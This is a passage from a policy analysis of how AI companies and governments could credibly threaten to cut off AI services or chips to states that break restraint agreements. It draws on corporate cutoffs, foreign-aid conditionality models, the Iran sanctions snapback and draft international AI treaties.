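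An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the decision to stop selling AI to Chinese firms would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", a figure repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its annual revenue was running above $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent of revenue. Amodei later called the loss a significant portion of the company's revenue at the time, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic says blocking China from Claude cost it hundreds of millions*. A lawyer quoted in Dawn thought the immediate effect might be modest, because the affected companies already faced barriers and had been choosing Chinese models.

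These estimates all come from outsiders without access to Anthropic's accounts or from Anthropic itself, which has no reason to play down the cost of a decision it presents as a sacrifice. But it is clear enough that Anthropic gave up sales the law allowed, and it expected competitors to pick up some of them. It said it wanted to keep its technology from Chinese military and intelligence agencies, so its managers evidently gave some weight to a security benefit that they shared with everyone else. The distinction drawn above between company and government is therefore too sharp for a company like this.

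OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a programming tool that runs on several companies' AI models, was partly commercial. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted in court that xAI used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own.

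Neither side seems to have had much to lose. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of its traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promptly offered Cursor more computing power for its own models. Developers could also keep using OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI did not disclose the contract's value, but it probably lost less than that amount because some of the traffic could return by these routes.

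The Cursor case does suggest one reason a company might welcome a cutoff after a breakout. A state that starts its own frontier AI project becomes a competitor, and it may use the company's service to train its models, as xAI did. Supplying the violator then hurts the company, whether or not the company cares about international security. This motive is strongest when the project looks likely to succeed and the company believes it can detect the copying.

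Only one well-known cutoff involves part of a foreign state. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft reviewed its business records, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and its employees had been protesting for months against its work for the Israeli military.

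Microsoft kept its other Israeli business, including cybersecurity work. It did not say what the withdrawal cost, but one unit's spending on some services must have been a tiny part of Microsoft's roughly $282 billion in revenue that year. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's instead. A company that withdraws alone may therefore lose the sale without depriving the customer of much.

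| Cutoff | Customer | Did law compel it? | Loss against the company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | Chinese companies | Yes | About 6% of the quarter's revenue, plus the $4.5 billion charge |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Companies owned from China and other excluded regions | No | About 4%, if the loss was $200 million |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | A unit of the Israeli defence ministry | No | Undisclosed, certainly far below 1% |
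| OpenAI and Cursor, announced August 2026 | A private company | No, the contract allowed it | Undisclosed, probably small |
| Nvidia's H200 and related chips, November 2026 | Chinese companies | No | About 2% of the quarter's revenue |

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI company cutting off a national government that was a major customer, possibly only because the situation has rarely arisen. Where the cost is known, voluntary cutoffs cost the provider no more than a few percent of revenue, and the largest loss in the table followed a government order. A recipient that bought a tenth of a company's output could not predict from precedent what the company would do.

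### How many companies left Russia?

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many more companies faced a similar choice at once. Researchers disagree about how many withdrew. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and his team at Yale publicly listed more than 1,000 companies that had said they were cutting back their Russian operations further than sanctions required. Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani, in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia* (2022), studied 1,404 companies from the European Union and the G7 countries that had Russian subsidiaries before the invasion. They found that 8.5 percent had disposed of at least one by late November 2022.

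Sonnenfeld disputed the second figure, arguing that many of the firms in the data were not really Western multinationals. But much of the gap comes from what each side counted. A company that closed its shops in March 2022 but still held the leases in November had left by Yale's measure and stayed by Evenett and Pisani's. Yale credited companies for announcements, some of which covered only new investment or advertising. Evenett and Pisani counted a company as staying even if it wanted to sell and could not.

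Selling was difficult because the Russian government had to approve many sales, and it came to demand large discounts and a payment to the state budget. In July 2023 it seized control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg, which had both been trying to leave. Later counts of completed exits therefore depend on Russia's power over foreign property as well as the companies' willingness to leave.

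Cutting off an AI service only requires suspending supply, so suspensions are the closer comparison. Many companies did suspend supply to Russia, often under pressure from customers and staff and before the law required it. But Russia was a small market for most of the large companies, and sanctions had already made it harder to get paid there. The companies' trouble recovering their property is more relevant where an AI provider has built something in the recipient's country.

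### Data centres on the recipient's soil

Rich states that want AI services often want to host the data centres too. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the government, agreed to build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle to operate. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its investment in the country would total $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029.

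The threat of a cutoff is stronger if the recipient financed the data centre, because the recipient would be left with an expensive building and no service. If the company financed it, the company may permanently lose the equipment, because the recipient can cut the power, refuse to let the chips leave, or take over the site.

A recipient that seizes a data centre also loses less from a cutoff. In the worked example, a recipient that can replace a share *x* of the service after a cutoff gets 3 + 4*x* from breakout and 4 from restraint, so it is deterred only if *x* is below one-quarter. If it held a quarter of the computers serving it and could run them without help, the threat of losing the rest would not deter it. In practice, the provider could delete its own models from the machines, and the chips would need software and spare parts. But the recipient could still run published models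 on them or use them for its own frontier project.

Some of these centres would also serve customers in other countries, in which case scarcity would no longer make a cutoff cheap. If the local data centre in the hypothetical were five times as large, with the extra space serving other customers at the same margin, that space would bring in another $640 million a year after running costs. If the state responded to a cutoff by closing the whole site while computing power was scarce, the company would have nowhere to move those customers, and its loss would rise from $160 million back to $800 million.

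The recipient may also own part of the provider. MGX, a state-backed investment fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI. A minority shareholder can seldom veto a cutoff, but AI companies expect to need much more capital, and a rich shareholder can decline to provide it. In a July 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, which WIRED published, Amodei acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company, but argued that it should take their money anyway.

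Assets can give the provider's side leverage too. According to the White House, the Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in its own territory. If the Emirates broke an agreement, the American government could freeze those holdings without interrupting any company's sales. The Emirates could respond by closing the American-run sites in Abu Dhabi, so each government would have to consider how much of its own property was in the other's territory.

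## Which arrangements make a costly cutoff more credible?

A company and its government may both prefer to keep supplying a state that has broken its promise. A provider that wants recipients to believe its threat therefore has to act before any breach. It can let someone else decide whether to end the benefit, promise the forfeited benefit to other recipients, change its own incentives, or arrange for the benefit to end unless somebody acts to continue it. All of these fail if the provider can easily reverse them later.

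### Letting someone else decide

Svensson suggests that donors who give in out of concern for the poor could delegate aid decisions to an agency that is less averse to poverty. Economists had earlier proposed that governments control inflation in a similar way, by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In the invented example of countries A and B, an agency that minded inequality less would give A less extra aid after it refused a reform, so A would accept more reforms.

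Hagen (2003), in *Samaritan Agents?*, shows that a donor with little interest in redistribution can gain by committing a larger share of its aid to countries where aid is less productive. Such a donor should delegate to an agent that cares more about inequality than it does, rather than to a tougher one.

A company selling AI services has different reasons from its government for giving in to a violator, so the government would want the cutoff decided by an agency with no stake in the profit or the alliance. In the worked example, such an agency would be indifferent between supplying a violator and cutting it off, so it would also need a reason to act, such as a legal duty.

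The agency's preferences matter little if the government can overrule it. After a breakout, the government and company together gain 3 by restoring the service, so a government that counts both losses will overrule the agency unless the resulting legal trouble or lost votes outweigh that gain. The recipient keeps its promise only if the chance of a cutoff is above three-quarters, so the threat fails if the government overrules the agency in a little more than a quarter of cases. Congress let presidents waive its nuclear rules for Pakistan, and President Trump reopened chip sales that his own administration had restricted.

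No single government can easily overrule an international agency. *On foreign aid effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez, 2021) describes how Norway made its aid to Tanzania conditional on Tanzania reaching agreements with the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. It cites a study that found aid through international agencies more effective than direct aid between 1970 and 2001, but also notes accusations that the Fund and the Bank favour politically important governments. This evidence does not show how often agencies stop paying after a breach.

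### Promising the forfeited share to others

Aid officials often keep paying because they have no other use for money they have already committed. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, proposes that a donor commit one sum to a group of countries and divide it according to their relative performance. Money withheld from one country then goes to the others. The comparison also helps the donor distinguish bad policy from bad luck, since a fall in export prices that hurts every country does little to change their ranking.

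Competition between recipient countries addresses the pressure to spend, but not the donor's concern for the poor. An altruistic donor would still shift money to the poorer country, so competition helps only if the donor divides the money by performance instead of need.

Suppose an AI provider reserves 12 units of computing power for three recipients, 4 for each, and promises that if one breaks out, the other two will get 6 each. If they pay the same price for the extra units, the provider loses no profit from a cutoff. Its total loss falls from 3 to 1, all of it from the damaged alliance. It would still rather supply the violator. But the other two now have a claim to the forfeited units, and the threat becomes credible if their anger at being denied them would hurt the provider by more than 1.

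The provider could get around this by buying more computers and serving all three, so the promise works best when computing power is scarce. Svensson also acknowledges that recipients could collude. If all three broke out together, nobody would be left to receive the forfeited units. Recipients would also have reason to accuse each other falsely, so someone independent would have to establish whether a breach had occurred.

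Svensson expects resistance inside aid agencies, because managers would lose discretion and face harder choices. A donor could start by distributing only part of its budget this way. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency founded in 2004, similarly selects countries by comparing their policy scores with those of countries at similar income levels. It ended its programmes in Madagascar and Mali after coups in 2009 and 2012. But American law restricts aid after a coup, so competition between countries may have had little effect on those decisions.

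### Penalizing a provider that gives in

Candel-Sánchez (2014), in *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness*, proposes penalizing donors that pay governments that have not carried out their reforms. In his model, reform makes each unit of aid more effective but hurts the recipient's government politically. The donor wants to bring average consumption in the recipient country close to a target and to spend less.

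In one numerical example, the target is 10 and full reform doubles the effect of aid.

| | Extent of reform | Aid | Average consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor can bind itself | 100% | 4.9 | 9.75 |
| Donor decides after seeing the reform | 15% | 8.3 | 9.57 |

A donor that cannot bind itself spends 70 percent more than one that can, and achieves slightly less. Under the proposed penalty, the donor pays a charge on each unit of aid it gives. The charge is 2.5 if the government has made no reforms and zero after full reform. By Candel-Sánchez's formulas, a donor facing this penalty would still give 8.25 to a government that had made no reforms, compared with 9.5 without the penalty. That reduction is enough to make full reform the government's best choice, so the donor never pays the penalty and doesn't have to threaten a complete cutoff.

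The right penalty depends on the political cost of reform, which only the recipient knows. The recipient might understate this cost to keep the donor's penalty low. Candel-Sánchez therefore has the recipient report the cost while the donor announces how severe its own penalty should be. The donor sets the penalty high enough that the recipient gains nothing by lying.

In the worked example, the penalty for supplying a violator would have to exceed 3, the provider's loss from a cutoff.

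Someone has to enforce the penalty, and Candel-Sánchez suggests doing so through a treaty among donors or a contract that ties an aid agency's funding to its conduct. He concedes that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have lost credibility as enforcers, but thinks they might be better at disciplining donors than recipients. He warns that officials who face penalties for improper payments may set easier conditions. A provider could also avoid a penalty by declining to find that the recipient had breached the conditions.

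He also suggests that donors post a bond, which they would get back in full only if the recipient met the conditions. In the worked example, a bond would not help if its return depended only on the recipient's conduct. After a breakout, the provider would have lost the bond whatever it did next, so it would continue to supply. For the bond to help, the provider has to be able to recover it by cutting off the violator.

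### Paying the provider to stop

A reward for carrying out the cutoff can have the same effect as a penalty for giving in. The reward also has to exceed 3, and its effect depends on what triggers it.

| Arrangement | After breakout: supply or cut off | After restraint: supply or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 2 or −1 | 7 or 4 |
| 3.5 for any cutoff | 2 or 2.5 | 7 or 7.5 |
| 3.5 for a cutoff after a proven breach | 2 or 2.5 | 7 or 4 |
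| Penalty of 3.5 for supplying a violator | −1.5 or −1 | 7 or 4 |

Paying the provider whenever it cuts off a recipient makes the threat credible, but it also gives the provider a reason to cut off a recipient that has kept its word. The payment therefore has to depend on proof of a breach, and someone other than the provider should judge whether a breach occurred.

Other states that benefit from the recipient's restraint could pay for a cutoff, but they would have to put the money into a fund beforehand and give up control of it. Otherwise, in a single round, they would face the same problem as the provider, because once the recipient has broken out, paying for a cutoff will not restore what they have lost. If the threat worked, the fund would never have to pay out.

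States that carry out a cutoff together could also compensate each other. *Forging a global environmental agreement through trade sanctions on free riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2014) models a climate agreement among ten countries. Nine have joined and threaten to stop all trade with the tenth unless it joins too. The threat is credible only if none of the nine would be worse off carrying it out.

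Eichner and Pethig computed results for many combinations of climate damage, demand for fuel and the cost of extracting it. In some, the last country would have joined without an embargo, and in others it would have stayed out despite one. Where an embargo would have made the difference, some members always lost by imposing it, so the threat was not credible. Payments from members that gained to members that lost could make it credible in some cases with moderate extraction costs, but not when those costs were very low or very high.

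Such payments work only if the members gain as a group, because the payments only redistribute that gain. Eichner and Pethig also assume that members will make the payments once the embargo begins, but a member that already has the embargo it wanted might be tempted not to pay.

In a single round of the worked example, neither the company nor its government gains from a cutoff, so no payment between them can make the threat credible. If the government compensates the company for its lost profit of 2, the government's loss rises from 1 to 3. A payment can help when a cutoff can restore restraint in later rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9, a government that pays the company 2 in each period of a four-period cutoff averages about 2.2 per period, compared with nothing if it gives in.

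Compensating the company for its losses would remove much of its reason to lobby against the cutoff or carry it out slowly. The American government did something similar in 1980 when it took over grain exporters' contracts, but only after announcing the embargo. A recipient would find the threat easier to believe if the money were already set aside or the company already had a legal right to it. Otherwise a legislature could refuse to pay when the payment came due. Full compensation also has a drawback, because a company that expects it will worry less about building data centres that only one customer can use.

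### A deposit from the recipient

The recipient could provide the money itself by leaving a deposit with a third party. Suppose it deposits 3.5, and the provider receives the money only if it cuts off the recipient after a breach. The provider then gets 2.5 from a cutoff and 2 from continuing to supply, so it appears to have a reason to cut off the recipient.

But the two sides could make a deal. The recipient could ask for its deposit back and offer the provider 1 to keep supplying. The provider would get 3 instead of 2.5, and the recipient would get 6, more than the 4 it gets from restraint. The recipient would expect such a deal, so it would break out.

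The arrangement is safer if the third party hands over the deposit as soon as it confirms the breach, whatever the provider does next. Even if the provider then continued the service, the recipient would get only 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 from breakout, so it would keep its promise. The provider also has no reason to give the money back. A large enough deposit therefore deters a breach even if the provider is unwilling to cut off the service. It works somewhat like the fine in a period of penance, except that the recipient has already paid.

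The difficulty is persuading the recipient to hand over the money. A state that never joined the agreement would get 3 from its own frontier project. An honest recipient would join only if the risk of losing both its deposit and the service through a mistaken or dishonest finding was below about 13 percent. A government would have further reason to refuse if it feared its deposit might be used as leverage in another dispute. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank reserves, which made the danger of holding assets abroad clear.

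The provider could build up the deposit gradually by holding back part of each year's benefit. The recipient would risk less at the start, but it would also have little to lose by breaking out in the first years. Deterrence would weaken again near the end of the agreement if the recipient was about to get its money back.

### Benefits that lapse unless someone renews them

A provider could sell access to a model under a licence that expires every few months, or supply chips that stop working unless their digital licence is renewed. The chip licence gives the provider some ability to cut off hardware it has already delivered, though the recipient might still bypass the licence check or stockpile chips that don't need a licence.

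Expiry alone doesn't make the provider more willing to end the benefit, because the provider still does better by renewing the licence after a breakout than by letting it lapse. If an ally resents a lapse less than an active cutoff, the provider's loss may shrink from 3 to 2, but it will still renew. American aid to Pakistan also depended on an annual certificate, which presidents signed for years.

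Expiry helps more when several people have to agree to the renewal. Suppose three officials must all approve it, and each decides independently. If each has a 38 percent chance of refusing after a breakout, the licence is more than 75 percent likely to lapse. But if each also refuses an honest recipient 5 percent of the time, that recipient loses its licence in about 14 percent of cases. Deterring a breakout would then require each official to refuse a violator at least 53 percent of the time.

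### The snapback against Iran

The best-known benefit with such a default was the sanctions relief that Iran received under its 2015 nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations lifted most of the sanctions it had imposed over that programme. Security Council Resolution 2231 set out how the sanctions could return:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Security Council of what it considers a significant failure by Iran to keep its commitments.
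2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. The resolution needs at least nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the 30th day.

Russia or China could ordinarily have protected Iran by vetoing new sanctions. Under the snapback, a veto could only end sanctions relief, so the relief could continue only if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

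The procedure still depended on agreement about who could start it. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to use the snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, mainly arguing that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council's president took no action.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief failed, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

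The three European governments also had a deadline, because their power to restore the sanctions would have expired with the resolution on 18 October 2025. They risked losing that power if they kept accepting promises from Iran. A provider could set itself a similar deadline by limiting its power to revoke a benefit to a short period after a breach.

Iran, Russia and China said the snapback was invalid because the Europeans had broken their own commitments and had not followed the deal's dispute procedure. They also said the whole resolution had expired in October. Western governments treated the sanctions as binding, and the European Union restored its own. Russia and China opposed reviving the UN bodies that had monitored compliance. The clause changed what the Council had to agree on, but it could not force governments that rejected the result to apply the sanctions.

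The episode is good evidence that a default can overcome a veto by the recipient's friends, but weak evidence about costly cutoffs, because American sanctions had already driven most European companies out of Iran. An expiring chip licence would depend less on other governments because the chip would stop working, but it would not prevent a rival supplier from selling replacements.

### Cutting off in stages

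Withdrawing only part of a service reduces the provider's loss, but also the recipient's. If payoffs change in proportion to the share withdrawn, the provider in the worked example loses 1.5 by withdrawing half the service, and the recipient still gets more from breakout (5) than from restraint (4). The provider has to withdraw more than three-quarters of the service to deter a breakout in a single round.

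A schedule that starts with small penalties can fail even if it ends in a complete cutoff. Suppose the provider withdraws a quarter of the service in the period of the breach, half in the next, and so on, but restores everything once the recipient returns to restraint. The recipient can breach for two periods, gaining 2 and then 1, and return to restraint before the third. The schedule deters this only if some of the penalty continues after the recipient is complying again.

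The provider can reduce its own loss by withdrawing only the benefits that are worth much more to the recipient than to itself. If rented training chips provided 3.2 of the recipient's 4 units of value but only 0.8 of the provider's profit of 2, withdrawing them alone would deter a breakout. If this did not damage the alliance, the provider would lose 0.8 instead of 3. It would still need a reason to accept that loss, but a much smaller payment or a modest hope of restoring restraint would be enough. The European Union did the opposite with Cambodia when it spared the exports that mattered most for jobs.

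Restraint can also be partial, which makes a graduated benefit more useful. Candel-Sánchez designs a rule under which aid rises continuously with reform, so that a government that does half of what it promised still gets some aid. If *z* is the amount of reform and *y* the amount of aid, the rule makes aid rise at the rate

*y*′(*z*) = (*θ*<sub>D</sub>/*θ*<sub>R</sub>) × (*c<sub>z</sub>*/*c<sub>y</sub>*).

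Here *θ*<sub>D</sub> and *θ*<sub>R</sub> measure how much the donor and the recipient's government care about consumption in the recipient country, and *c<sub>z</sub>* and *c<sub>y</sub>* are the extra consumption from a little more reform and a little more aid. Under the rule, the donor pays enough extra aid for each additional step of reform to benefit the government as much as that step benefits the donor. The government therefore takes the donor's gain into account when it decides how much to reform.

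The model shows how a recipient would respond to a graduated benefit, but it assumes that the donor would follow the rule. Candel-Sánchez argues that flexibility makes conditions more credible. This is plausible when the alternative is a complete cutoff for a small breach, which nobody would expect the donor to carry out. In an AI agreement, a provider could reduce the computing power it supplies in proportion to how far a state had exceeded a limit on training. It would still need a stronger response to a state that had decided to build a frontier model regardless of the consequences.

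### What draft AI agreements say about enforcement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. States would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>.

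The draft uses rewards and penalties to bring in other states. States that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For those that held out, Scher and colleagues propose economic sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. The coalition would also disrupt dangerous AI development if necessary, so a recipient that pursued it would risk more than losing its benefits.

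Having both leading AI powers in the agreement would also make a cutoff harder to escape, because a recipient cut off by one could not simply turn to the other. But the two governments would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and if a cutoff needed the consent of both, either could block it to protect its own allies.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes exclusion part of the treaty's main purpose. For everyone's safety, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A government that accepted the draft's view of the danger would have its own reason to stop supplying a violator, because continuing would harm the government too.

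The treaty would create an international agency with a 15-member executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats, but most decisions would need only a majority vote, so a single powerful ally could not protect a violator as easily as it can in the Security Council.

Some of the draft's defaults favour the state under supervision. A government would have to report a training run between the two thresholds before starting it, but could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend the deadline by giving notice. Its director could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Under the Iran snapback, by contrast, inaction ended the benefit.

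Members would fund the agency's regular budget through compulsory contributions based on the UN's scale. They could also contribute voluntarily to safety research and to helping members use safe AI. The budget provisions include no compensation for a company that loses a customer or a government that loses an ally by enforcing the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, but consider this harm smaller than the danger of continuing the race. A government that agreed when it signed might still be reluctant to accept its share of the losses when an important partner broke the rules.
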